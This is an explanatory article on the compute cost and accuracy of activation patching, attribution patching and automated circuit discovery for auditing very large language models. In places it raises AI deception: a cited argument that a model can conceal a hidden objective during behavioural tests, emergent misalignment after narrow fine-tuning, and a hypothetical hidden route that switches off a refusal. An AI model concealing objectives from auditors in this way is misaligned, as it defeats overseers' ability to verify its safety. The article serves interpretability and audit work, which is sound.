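# Compute cost and accuracy in circuit discovery for audits of very large language models

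## What activation patching measures and what an auditor wants from it

Circuit discovery is the search for the parts of a language model that cause a particular behavior. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained models. Its basic experiment is activation patching, in which a researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces a single internal value with the value from another prompt, and measures how much the output changes. Most of what researchers know about the method comes from small models. Auditors have reason to want to use it on very large ones, but testing every part of those models separately takes an enormous number of runs, and gradient-based estimates, which need less compute, can be badly wrong.

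### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the running vector at each position, usually called the residual stream, as a shared memory. Every layer contains an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Each block reads the stream and adds its output back in.

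The attention block consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and carry information from earlier token positions to later ones. The MLP block processes each position separately. Each of its neurons responds to some pattern in the stream and, when active, adds its own fixed vector to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. Because every part adds its contribution to the stream, a researcher can replace one part's contribution and let the rest of the computation continue from there.

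A forward pass is a single run from tokens to logits. A backward pass starts from one output score and works back through the layers, computing the rate at which the score would change with a very small change in each internal value. These rates are called gradients. Activation patching uses only forward passes.

### One experiment, step by step

The natural next word after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" is "Mary". Researchers call predicting this word indirect object identification. It became a standard test case after Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced in *Interpretability in the Wild* how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, performs the task. Neel Nanda's post *Attribution Patching* pairs this sentence, called the clean prompt, with a corrupted prompt in which "Mary gave the bag to" replaces "John gave the bag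 to", so the right ending becomes "John".

The experiment also needs an output score, a single number that measures the behaviour. Here it is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 sentences of this type, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's logit for the correct name was 3.56 higher than its logit for the other name on average, and was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time. The corrupted prompt is a sentence of the same type with the names' roles reversed, so its score should be near −3.56.

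The researcher picks a component, such as one attention head, and runs the model three times. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt and the researcher records the score. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt and the researcher records the score and stores the head's output. In the patched run, the model processes the clean prompt again, but the researcher replaces the head's output with the stored one and the model recomputes everything after it. Suppose the clean run scores 3.6, the corrupted run −3.6 and the patched run 1.8. The head's effect is then −1.8, which accounts for a quarter of the 7.2-point difference between the clean and corrupted runs.

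Some activations don't need to be tested. In GPT-2, the activations at each word depend only on that word and the words before it, and the two prompts are identical until the name after the comma, where one has "John" and the other "Mary". Every activation before that name is therefore the same in both runs, so swapping it changes nothing.

### Two directions

The swap can also be done in reverse, by putting a clean value into the corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patch in this direction and divide the change in score by the gap between the clean and corrupted scores, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this direction denoising and the original one noising. They stress that the two are not symmetric. Noising shows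 whether the model needs a component's clean value to maintain the behaviour, while denoising shows whether that value is enough to restore it.

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show how noising and denoising differ. If a behaviour requires both A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, so noising finds both. Restoring only one leaves the other corrupted, so denoising finds neither. If A or B alone is enough, the results are reversed. Restoring either one restores the behaviour, but corrupting either one has no visible effect because the other still works. Real models contain structures of the second kind. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name to the output only after the heads that normally do so have been knocked out. Backups usually compensate only partially. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backups replaced about 70%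 of the lost contribution, so the original component's effect was still visible but made it look much less important than it is.

One sentence pair proves little, so researchers average over many. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, a Google DeepMind paper, define the effect of a component $n$ on one pair, in the noising direction, as

$$I(n; x^{\text{clean}}, x^{\text{corr}}) = \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(n \leftarrow n(x^{\text{corr}})))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}})\big)$$

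where $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $\mathcal{L}$ is the output score, and the "do" term forces the component to take its value from the corrupted prompt. The average effect over a collection $\mathcal{D}$ of prompt pairs is

$$I(n) = \mathbb{E}_{(x^{\text{clean}},\, x^{\text{corr}}) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[I(n; x^{\text{clean}}, x^{\text{corr}})\big]$$

and they rank components by its absolute size, $|I(n)|$. The average can hide things. A component that raises the score by 2 on half the pairs and lowers it by 2 on the other half has an average effect of zero.

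### What the prompts and the score leave out

Patching detects only the components that respond differently to the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between these prompts locates the components that distinguish the two politicians, but not those that make the model answer with a country, since both prompts require a country as the answer.

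So changing the corrupted prompt changes what patching measures. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) corrupts the store sentence by replacing the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally". The model then assigns "John" and "Mary" about equal probability, so the corrupted score is near zero instead of near −3.56. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, says that the corrupted input largely defines the task. For auditors, *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends running several sets of prompts and tracking how the results vary.

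The choice of output score also affects the result. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component adding 2 to a logit may raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. They prefer the logit difference, which responds more evenly. However, the corrupted run usually puts high probability on the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model can weaken that answer and look like a recovery. Checking the two logits separately shows whether this has happened.

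Behaviours that worry auditors rarely show up in a single next word. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studies models that become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on bad advice in a narrow area such as medicine. This behaviour spans many tokens, and the paper traces it with a score based on a direction in the model's activations instead of a pair of candidate words. An auditor who relies on such a score also has to trust that the direction represents the behaviour.

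### Choosing the unit

A component can be as large as a whole layer or as small as one neuron. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, a residual stream 768 numbers wide, and 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 MLP blocks. A researcher can patch a component at all token positions together or at one position at a time. Patching one position at a time multiplies the number of patches by the length of the prompt, which is 14 tokens for the store sentence.

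| Unit | Number in GPT-2 small | Number with each of 14 positions separate |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 12 | 168 |
| Attention head | 144 | 2,016 |
| MLP neuron | 36,864 | 516,096 |
| Learned feature | 147,456 to 1,179,648 | about 2.1 to 16.5 million |

Because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that re-expresses the model's activations as a combination of many learned features, only a few of them active at once. Zhang and colleagues report that the number of features is usually 16 to 128 times the width of the stream. The table assumes one such set of features per layer.

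An edge is a connection that feeds one component's output into another's input. A model has more edges than components because each head or MLP block adds to a stream that every later one takes as input. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, but Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges in it. If two components both affect the output, patching the edge between them shows whether one affects it through the other.

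Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with coarse units and moving to finer ones where the coarse results look interesting. This saves runs, but a large block can look unimportant if it contains one neuron that pushes the score up and another that pushes it down. Fine units avoid this problem but require many more runs. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model.

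### Circuits and faithfulness

A circuit is a small set of components or edges that a researcher claims produces a given behaviour. The circuit that Wang and colleagues reported for identifying indirect objects has 26 attention heads and covers 1.1% of all pairs of head and token position.

The usual check on a circuit is its faithfulness: how much of the behaviour survives when only the circuit is left intact. The researcher feeds in the clean prompt, replaces everything outside the circuit with corrupted values, and reads off the score. Mueller and colleagues define it as

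$$f = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(\mathcal{C})$ is the score with only the circuit intact, $m(\mathcal{N})$ is the full model's score, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with every component replaced. If the full model scores 3.6, the fully corrupted one 0 and the circuit 3.1, faithfulness is about 0.86.

A model can have more than one faithful circuit for the same task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using words of different frequency. The circuits differed in structure, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that the circuits computed different things. A single extracted circuit is therefore better read as one sufficient set of parts than as a full list of the parts that matter.

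### What an audit needs to know

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase to mean outside experts checking leading AI developers' safety and security claims with access to non-public information, which can include the inside of the model. Some of those claims are that a model lacks a certain property. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that new laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. They argue that testing the model's answers cannot supply this evidence, because a model that conceals an objective during the test gives the same answers as a model without one. They want auditors to add internal evidence, including activation patching, but concede that interpretability is not yet mature enough to settle such claims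 alone.

Suppose a developer states that its model reliably refuses to help with bioweapons and names a group of attention heads as the mechanism. The auditor wants to know whether those heads drive the refusals, and because the group is small, a few patched runs per prompt will test this. The auditor also wants to know whether anything else is involved, such as a second route that switches the refusal off under some conditions. That search has to cover every other component in the model.

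When there are too many components to patch, the auditor ranks them all with a score that takes little compute and patches only those at the top. This screening can produce false positives and false negatives, and the false negatives are much worse. A false positive is a component that ranks high although its true effect is small. Patching it wastes some runs but reveals the error. A false negative is a component that ranks low although its true effect is large. It is never patched, so the procedure doesn't reveal the error, and the audit report will list the component among those that do not matter.

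Exact patching can also miss components. When Zhang and Nanda patched the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time, every head they flagged belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had already mapped. But with the logit difference as the score, they detected only one of the three main heads that copy the name to the output. An auditor without the earlier map would not have known that two were missing.

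How much an audit can rule out depends on its coverage, which is the share of components, prompts and behaviours whose effects it has measured exactly or bounded. Patching all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 500 sentence pairs covers every head for one behaviour and one style of sentence. It leaves the neurons untested, and Heimersheim and Nanda caution that patching results do not extend beyond the prompts used to produce them. In the emergent misalignment paper, the rankings of heads come from 50 prompts. Testing more behaviours also adds work, because each usually needs its own prompt pairs. An auditor can compute scores for two behaviours from the same runs only if they share the same prompts.

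Patching every component individually doesn't test combinations of components. If either of two heads is enough to produce a behaviour, noising them one at a time may show almost no effect, and the auditor has to patch both together to see it. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs.

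## The cost of patching every component

Patching all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 500 sentence pairs takes 72,000 patched runs. But each run is small, because the model has only 124 million parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and the sentences are 14 tokens long. Together, the runs take less than twice as much arithmetic as a single run of a 70-billion-parameter model on 1,024 tokens (about 750 words). Patching every component of a larger model takes more compute because there are more components to patch and each run takes more arithmetic.

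### From runs to operations

An exhaustive sweep patches every component on every prompt pair. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that the number of forward passes grows with the number of components times the number of pairs. The clean and corrupted runs add only two more passes per pair, because every patch on that pair can reuse their results.

During a forward pass, a standard model uses almost every parameter once per token, for one multiplication and one addition. A model with $N$ parameters therefore performs about $2NT$ operations on a prompt of $T$ tokens. For $K$ components and $P$ prompt pairs, the total is

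$$C \approx K \times P \times 2NT$$

If the sweep treats each token position separately, $K$ also grows with $T$, so doubling the prompt's length quadruples the compute. The formula leaves out the compute attention heads use to compare each token with earlier ones. This adds about 1% in the example below, but it grows with the square of the prompt's length.

### Chinchilla 70B

Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron-position combinations in Chinchilla, based on its 80 layers of 32,768 neurons each. The costs below are rough estimates calculated from the model's dimensions, not published measurements.

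$$\text{components} = 80 \times 32{,}768 \times 1{,}024 \approx 2.7 \times 10^{9}$$

$$\text{one forward pass} = 2 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times 1{,}024 \approx 1.43 \times 10^{14} \text{ operations}$$

$$\text{one prompt pair} = (2.7 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.43 \times 10^{14}) \approx 3.9 \times 10^{23} \text{ operations}$$

DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass, so training Chinchilla took roughly $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Patching every neuron at every position for one prompt pair would take about two thirds as much computation as training.

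The times in the table are for an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU (the kind of chip that runs these models). Its peak speed is about $10^{15}$ 16-bit operations per second, and the times are calculated assuming it sustains 40% of that, or $4 \times 10^{14}$.

| Unit patched in Chinchilla | Runs per prompt pair | Operations | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole attention heads | 5,120 | $7.3 \times 10^{17}$ | 31 minutes |
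| Neurons, all positions together | 2.6 million | $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ | 11 days |
| Heads at each position | 5.2 million | $7.5 \times 10^{20}$ | 22 days |
| Neurons at each position | 2.7 billion | $3.9 \times 10^{23}$ | 31 years |

Across 500 prompt pairs, patching every whole head takes about 11 days of GPU time, which a machine with eight GPUs could finish in under a day and a half. Patching every neuron at each position takes about 15,000 years of GPU time. Gradient methods score all 2.7 billion neuron-position combinations with two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair.

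Real running times can be several times longer than the formula suggests. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) timed activation patching on 32 indirect-object sentences, on a machine with H100 GPUs. Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, took 0.34 seconds. At the speed assumed here, the formula gives about 0.05 seconds for three runs over 32 sentences of 14 tokens each. Software overhead and the small amount of work per run probably explain much of the gap.

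An error of that size does not change the conclusion about neurons, but it could matter to an auditor choosing between patching heads at each position and patching whole heads. The auditor also cannot determine from any cost estimate how many of the 2.7 billion neuron-position combinations affect the behaviour, or whether a quicker method would find them.

### What makes a sweep cheaper

A patch changes nothing in earlier layers or at earlier token positions. A researcher can therefore store the clean run's activations, restart from the patched layer and recompute only the patched position and those after it. On average, this halves both the layers and the positions to recompute, which cuts the neuron sweep from 31 years of GPU time to about 8. If the two prompts are also identical for their first half, the time falls by another factor of four, to about 2 years, because the researcher can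 skip the shared positions and the remaining patches come late in the prompt, where there is less to recompute. A sweep of whole heads across all positions saves less time, mainly by skipping layers.

The stored activations need little memory. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) calculate in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* that one type of activation takes about 2 gigabytes for 1,500 tokens in a model with 80 layers and a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide. Chinchilla has the same dimensions.

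Shorter prompts save far more. On a 14-token prompt, a sweep of Chinchilla's neurons at each position takes about $7 \times 10^{19}$ operations, or two days of GPU time instead of 31 years. Reaching that speed requires processing many patched runs in a batch. The model's parameters fill 140 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and an H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second from memory, so reading them all takes about 42 milliseconds. The arithmetic for 14 tokens takes only 5 milliseconds. In a batch, the GPU reads the parameters once for all the runs, which cuts GPU time by up to a factor of eight. At 1,024 tokens, the arithmetic takes 360 milliseconds, so batching saves almost nothing.

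Patching coarser units takes fewer runs but gives less detail. Patching each neuron at all positions together divides the number of runs by 1,024, and patching whole heads instead of neurons divides it by another 512.

Some finer units take less compute to patch than their number suggests because most are inactive at any given token position. Kramár and colleagues point to sparse autoencoders in which only 10 to 20 features are active at a position for every 500 neurons. Patching a feature that is inactive on both prompts has no effect, so a sweep of features would cover 20 to 50 times fewer units than a sweep of neurons. They caution that researchers do not yet know whether features this sparse can represent a frontier model's activations accurately enough.

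Mixture-of-experts models also leave much of the network idle, because each layer contains many separate MLP blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few. Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, one of the models in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026), has 80 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token, so a forward pass takes about a sixth of the arithmetic of an ordinary model of the same size. Neurons in experts that neither prompt activates don't need to be patched. The GPUs must still hold all 80 billion parameters, because the model may send the next token to any expert.

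### What makes it more expensive

Patching every edge takes far more runs than patching every head and MLP block. By the standard count, each attention head has three inputs (query, key and value), and each input receives an edge from the token embeddings and from every head and MLP block in earlier layers. Each MLP block has one input, which also receives edges from the heads in its own layer, and the final logits have one input. This rule gives the 32,491 edges already mentioned for GPT-2 small and the 386,713 that *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) reports for Llama-3.2-1B. For Chinchilla, it gives 39.7 million edges among 5,200 heads and MLP blocks. Patching each edge on a 1,024-token pair would take about 165 days of GPU time. Edges between individual neurons would number about 3.4 trillion, even without counting token positions separately.

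Longer inputs are a particular problem for auditors of AI agents, whose transcripts can run to 100,000 tokens or more. At that length, in a model with Chinchilla's dimensions, comparing tokens with one another takes about as much computation as everything else in the forward pass. A sweep of whole heads on one pair of transcripts would take about four days of GPU time. A sweep of neurons at each position would take about 12,000 times the computation used to train Chinchilla.

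The formula also applies only when a single forward pass reveals the behaviour. If the behaviour is a property of a whole answer, the model must generate the answer again after every patch, one token at a time. For a 500-token answer from a 70-billion-parameter model without batching, this means reading the parameters 500 times, which takes about 21 seconds of GPU time per patch.

Senthil Kumar ran a sweep of this kind to study how a built-in reasoning mode affects how well a model follows instructions such as "no commas". Each patch replaced one layer's attention output, MLP output or residual stream while the model processed the prompt. The model then generated its full response, and a program checked whether it followed the instruction. Because the units are this coarse, a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers needs only 120 patches per example. Senthil Kumar still left the 32-billion-parameter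 model out of the patching experiment for lack of resources.

### ACDC, a greedy search over edges

Researchers used to trace circuits by hand, patching one connection at a time and deciding where to look next. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with every edge in place and works backwards from the output:

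1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store all the activations.
2. Take the component nearest the output and choose one of the edges leading into it.
3. Replace the value carried by that edge with its corrupted value, run the model, and measure how far the predictions have moved from those of the full model. The usual measure is KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities.
4. If the divergence has grown by less than a chosen threshold, remove the edge for good, so that it carries its corrupted value in all later tests. Otherwise, restore it.
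5. Repeat for the component's other incoming edges, then move to the next component back, until none are left.

The edges that ACDC keeps form the circuit. In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and all 68 belonged to the circuit that researchers had previously found by hand.

ACDC needs a separate model run to decide whether to remove each edge, except for edges into a component it has already cut off from the output, which it can skip because they no longer affect the result. The search is greedy, so it never reconsiders a removal. Each test also depends on the removals before it, so ACDC has to test edges in order, whereas an exhaustive sweep can test thousands in a batch. In one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments, testing the edges in a different order produced a different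 circuit.

The search can also miss parts of the circuit. GPT-2 small contains heads that lower the score of the correct name in the store sentence. ACDC did not recover these heads when it used the logit difference, and with KL divergence it recovered them only at very small thresholds, which keep more edges. An auditor looking for something that suppresses a safe behaviour would want to find components like these.

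ACDC is slow even on small models. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PAHQ*, sped up each run instead of reducing the number of runs. Their method stores attention heads as 8-bit numbers and keeps full 32-bit precision only for the head whose edge is being tested. On GPT-2 small, this cut the search from 99 minutes to 21. With the whole model in 8 bits, the search took 28 minutes and was much less accurate. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the known circuit and 0.5 is chance, ordinary ACDC scored 0.98, the mixed-precision version 0.96 and the fully 8-bit version 0.53, because changes smaller than the smallest 8-bit step rounded to zero. This matters for audits of large models, which companies often compress to save money. Compression that barely alters a model's answers may still erase the small differences that patching has to measure. Wang, Yang and colleagues also describe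 exhaustive patching of models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters as an unsolved problem.

Other researchers avoid testing each edge separately by attaching an adjustable weight to every edge and training all the weights together, so that the weights on unneeded edges shrink toward zero. According to Makou and colleagues, this approach has been scaled to CodeLlama-13B, which is about 100 times larger than the models automated circuit searches usually handle.

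### Sets of components

All the sweeps above test one component or edge at a time. Adding up their results does not reliably predict what happens when several change together, because Wu and Barez point out that corrupting two edges at once generally has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects.

Patching a set of components takes one run, whatever the set's size, but the number of possible sets doubles with each additional component. Chinchilla's 5,120 heads form 13.1 million pairs, and testing them all on one 1,024-token prompt pair would take 54 days of GPU time. Testing all 22.4 billion groups of three would take over 250 years of GPU time and more than five times the computation used to train the model. The number of possible sets of any size has more than 1,500 digits.

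No improvement in hardware will make it possible to test every set of attention heads, so an auditor has to choose a few candidate sets or sample at random. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes a certificate for claims about sets of heads, and the compute it requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

### Models split across many GPUs

Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on a standard H100. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues estimate that a 530-billion-parameter model needs about 1 terabyte, so it must be spread across several machines. A common method is tensor parallelism, in which each GPU holds a slice of every layer. Desai and colleagues explain that the activations are then also split across GPUs, and that the software discards them as generation proceeds. Patching code has to find the right slice and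 replace it before the next step uses it.

Many interpretability tools are designed for a single GPU. Desai and colleagues compared their own system, which records activations from every layer during one ordinary run, with an older approach that reruns the model for each layer. On four GPUs, generating 500 tokens with Llama-3.1-8B while recording activations took 20 seconds with their system and 833 seconds with the older approach. Their system can also steer the model by adding to its activations, but they did not test it on patching sweeps, where each patch still needs a new run.

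Speed matters because even a modest sweep processes a lot of text. Patching Chinchilla's whole heads on 500 pairs of 1,024 tokens means running 2.6 billion tokens through the model. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a job of similar size, recording activations for 3 billion tokens. This would take about a year at 100 tokens per second. Goodfire adapted an inference server, software for serving a model to many users at once, aiming to process tens of thousands of tokens per second. Another tool, *vLLM Lens*, also builds on an inference server and can divide a model by layers, by slices of layers or by experts. Its developers measured it at 8 to 44 times the speed of existing tools on one GPU, though they expect a coming version of NNsight to catch up. They mention recent interpretability work on GLM-5, a model with about 750 billion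 parameters.

Researchers without such hardware can use the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service funded by the US National Science Foundation. They write an experiment with NNsight, a Python library, and send it to NDIF. NDIF runs it on an already loaded copy of the model that many users share, and returns only the requested results. Petals, an earlier system that spreads a model over volunteers' computers, has to send activations to the researcher's machine and back for each patch, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found it much slower for this purpose.

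In their tests, NDIF removed the wait for a model to load and added a roughly constant delay for communication. For models of about 3 billion parameters or more, it was faster than running the same experiment on a dedicated machine. The service is free, and the largest model featured on NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* is Llama-3.1-405B. But sharing a loaded copy does not reduce the number of runs. Llama-3.1-405B has 126 layers with 128 heads each, so patching each head once on a 1,024-token pair would still take about nine hours of GPU time at the speed assumed above.

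NDIF also cannot run models whose parameters are secret, including those behind GPT-4 and Claude. Anthropic's internal system for experiments on its own models, Garçon, lets researchers run arbitrary code, so each user needs a separate copy of the model for safety. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could install a system like NDIF on their own machines and give outsiders controlled access without releasing the parameters. Until companies do this, an auditor of a closed model depends on the developer for every patched run.

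## Estimating every effect from one gradient pass

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch without running it, by multiplying the gradient for each internal value by the change the patch would make to that value. At the GPU speed assumed above, estimating the effects of all 2.7 billion neuron-position combinations in Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt pair takes about 1.4 seconds, while exact patching would take 31 years. The estimate is good when the score changes roughly linearly with the internal value. If the response curves sharply, a component with a large effect can get an estimate near zero.

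### The formula

Suppose the prompt and the parameters stay fixed, so that the output score depends only on one component's activation. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces this curve with its tangent at a known point, here the activation on the clean prompt. The change along the tangent is the estimated effect:

$$\hat{I}(n; x^{\text{clean}}, x^{\text{corr}}) = \big(n(x^{\text{corr}}) - n(x^{\text{clean}})\big)^{\top} \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}}))}{\partial n}$$

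The first factor is the difference between the two activations, and the second is the gradient in the clean run. Both are lists of numbers, so the researcher multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. A head in GPT-2 small outputs 64 numbers, but suppose it output only two, (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 3) on the corrupted one, with a gradient of (0.5, −0.25). The differences, corrupted minus clean, are −2 and 2, so the estimate is −1.0 − 0.5 = −1.5. If the exact effect is −1.8, as in the earlier example, the estimate is off by a sixth.

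A backward pass uses the gradients at each layer to compute those at the layer before, so one pass produces the gradient for every activation in the model. Two forward passes, one on each prompt, give the activation differences. Multiplying each difference by its gradient takes less than a ten-thousandth of the arithmetic in a forward pass for Chinchilla's neurons.

Neel Nanda introduced the method in *Attribution Patching*, a write-up of an unfinished project at Anthropic. Researchers had already used similar formulas to choose which parts of a neural network to prune. Nanda patches in the denoising direction, so he takes the gradient in the corrupted run. Kramár and colleagues use the noising direction shown here. Nanda presents the method as a way to generate hypotheses to test by other means.

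Because the estimates are linear, a head's score over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position, and an MLP block's score is the sum of its neurons' scores. Linearity also means the scores contain no information about interactions between components.

Kramár and colleagues score a component over many prompt pairs by averaging the absolute values of its estimates. Averaging the signed estimates would let positive and negative ones cancel, and a small error could then hide a component that matters on most pairs. Using absolute values produces some false positives, because a component whose true effects cancel out across the pairs still gets a high score.

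### Scores without a useful gradient

Attribution patching doesn't work with some output scores, such as KL divergence, ACDC's usual measure. KL divergence is zero when nothing is patched, and because that is its minimum, every gradient there is also zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) avoids the problem by using scores such as the logit difference.

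The score must also change smoothly with the activations. A program that checks whether a finished response contains commas returns only yes or no, so it provides no gradient. A researcher can instead score the probability of a fixed response, but then the test doesn't show what the model would write after the patch.

### Compute and memory

Two forward passes and one backward pass take about as much compute as four forward passes. In Nanda's example, GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 25 heads, so patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, or 30,000 times as much compute. Nanda calls this comparison somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would first patch whole heads and split only the important ones by position.

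The figure of four may be a little high. In training, about half of the computation in a backward pass goes to gradients for the parameters. Attribution patching doesn't need these gradients, so software that skips them brings the total closer to three.

A backward pass needs more memory than a forward pass. During a forward pass, the GPU can discard a layer's activations once later layers no longer need them. The backward pass uses them again, so the software must either keep every layer's activations or recompute them. For Chinchilla with a 1,024-token prompt, the neuron activations take 5.4 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and the attention weights take another 10.7 gigabytes if stored in full. The corrupted run's activations also take up memory until the researcher has subtracted them. These amounts are all small compared with the 140 gigabytes of parameters.

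For a transcript of 100,000 tokens, the neuron activations would fill about 520 gigabytes and the full attention weights about 100 terabytes. The usual solution is to store the activations at a few layers and recompute the rest during the backward pass, which adds roughly one forward pass. Even with this extra pass, scoring every component on a pair of such transcripts would take about six minutes of GPU time, compared with four days for patching only the whole heads. An auditor would also need software that supports backward passes, and programs built only to serve a model to users often do not.

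### Scoring edges

Edges outnumber components, so a gradient method saves even more compute on them. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* counts over 1.5 million edges in Llama-3.1-8B. Nanda's post includes a first version of attribution patching for edges. Syed and colleagues developed it into edge attribution patching, which finds circuits by scoring every edge and keeping the highest-scoring ones.

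The method relies on the fact that a component's input is the sum of all earlier outputs. If head $u$ feeds head $v$, changing $u$'s contribution by some amount changes $v$'s input by the same amount, whichever component $u$ is. A single gradient at $v$'s input therefore serves all the edges leading into $v$:

$$\hat{I}(u \to v) = \big(u(x^{\text{corr}}) - u(x^{\text{clean}})\big)^{\top} \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_{\text{in}}}$$

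Here $v_{\text{in}}$ is the copy of the stream that $v$ reads, so the gradient counts only effects that pass through $v$.

The number of passes stays the same, but the multiplications are no longer negligible. Scoring Chinchilla's 39.7 million edges on a 1,024-token pair takes about as much arithmetic as four or five extra forward passes. The total is around 3 seconds of GPU time, compared with 165 days for patching every edge separately. Edges between individual neurons are much harder to score. Kramár and colleagues describe a shortcut that multiplies the model's parameter matrices together in advance, but for Chinchilla the resulting tables would hold 3.4 trillion numbers, almost 50 times as many as the model has parameters.

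Syed and colleagues tested the method on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already traced by hand. On two of them, its ranking separated the circuit's edges from the rest better than ACDC did. On the third, ACDC with KL divergence did better. They caution that circuits found by hand are imperfect.

Syed and colleagues then compared the scores with exact patching in a four-layer model that completes Python documentation. The match was weak. The R² was 0.27, so the estimates accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the exact effects. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.53, which they take as a sign that the method overstates effects by a factor of two. But an R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, and two sets of numbers with that correlation and the same spread give a slope of 0.52 even if neither set is larger overall. A few edges that start at the token embeddings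 give clearer evidence of overstatement. When the value on these edges was moved gradually from clean to corrupted, the score leveled off while the tangent kept rising.

The method can recover most of a known circuit even when many of its individual scores are wrong, but those scores matter more to an auditor looking for an unknown component.

### Saturation

Kramár and colleagues found two ways in which attribution patching produces false negatives. The first involves attention. A head compares its query, a vector computed at the current token, with a key computed at each token it can attend to. This gives each of those tokens a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If only one token's score changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

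$$\sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

where $s$ is that token's score relative to the other tokens combined. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, where the weight is close to 0 or 1. Researchers call it saturated there.

Suppose $s$ is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. The attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. But the slope of the curve at 6 is only 0.0025. Attribution patching multiplies this slope by the change of −8 in $s$, so it estimates a change of only −0.02 and misses almost all of the drop in the head's attention to the token.

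Patching in the other direction would give a much better estimate in this case. At −2 the slope is 0.105, so the estimate is 0.84, close to the true change of 0.88. But the same problem would then affect heads that are saturated on the corrupted prompt. A change that starts on the steep part of the curve causes the opposite error, a false positive. If $s$ rises from 0 to 8, the estimate is 2.0, although the weight can rise only from 0.5 to 1.

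The repair is to calculate the change in attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after. For a query, the researcher combines the corrupted query with the clean keys, runs the softmax again, and multiplies the change in each weight by the gradient for that weight:

$$\hat{I}_{\text{query}}(n) = \sum_k \big(\text{attn}_k^{\text{patched}} - \text{attn}_k^{\text{clean}}\big) \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \, \text{attn}_k}$$

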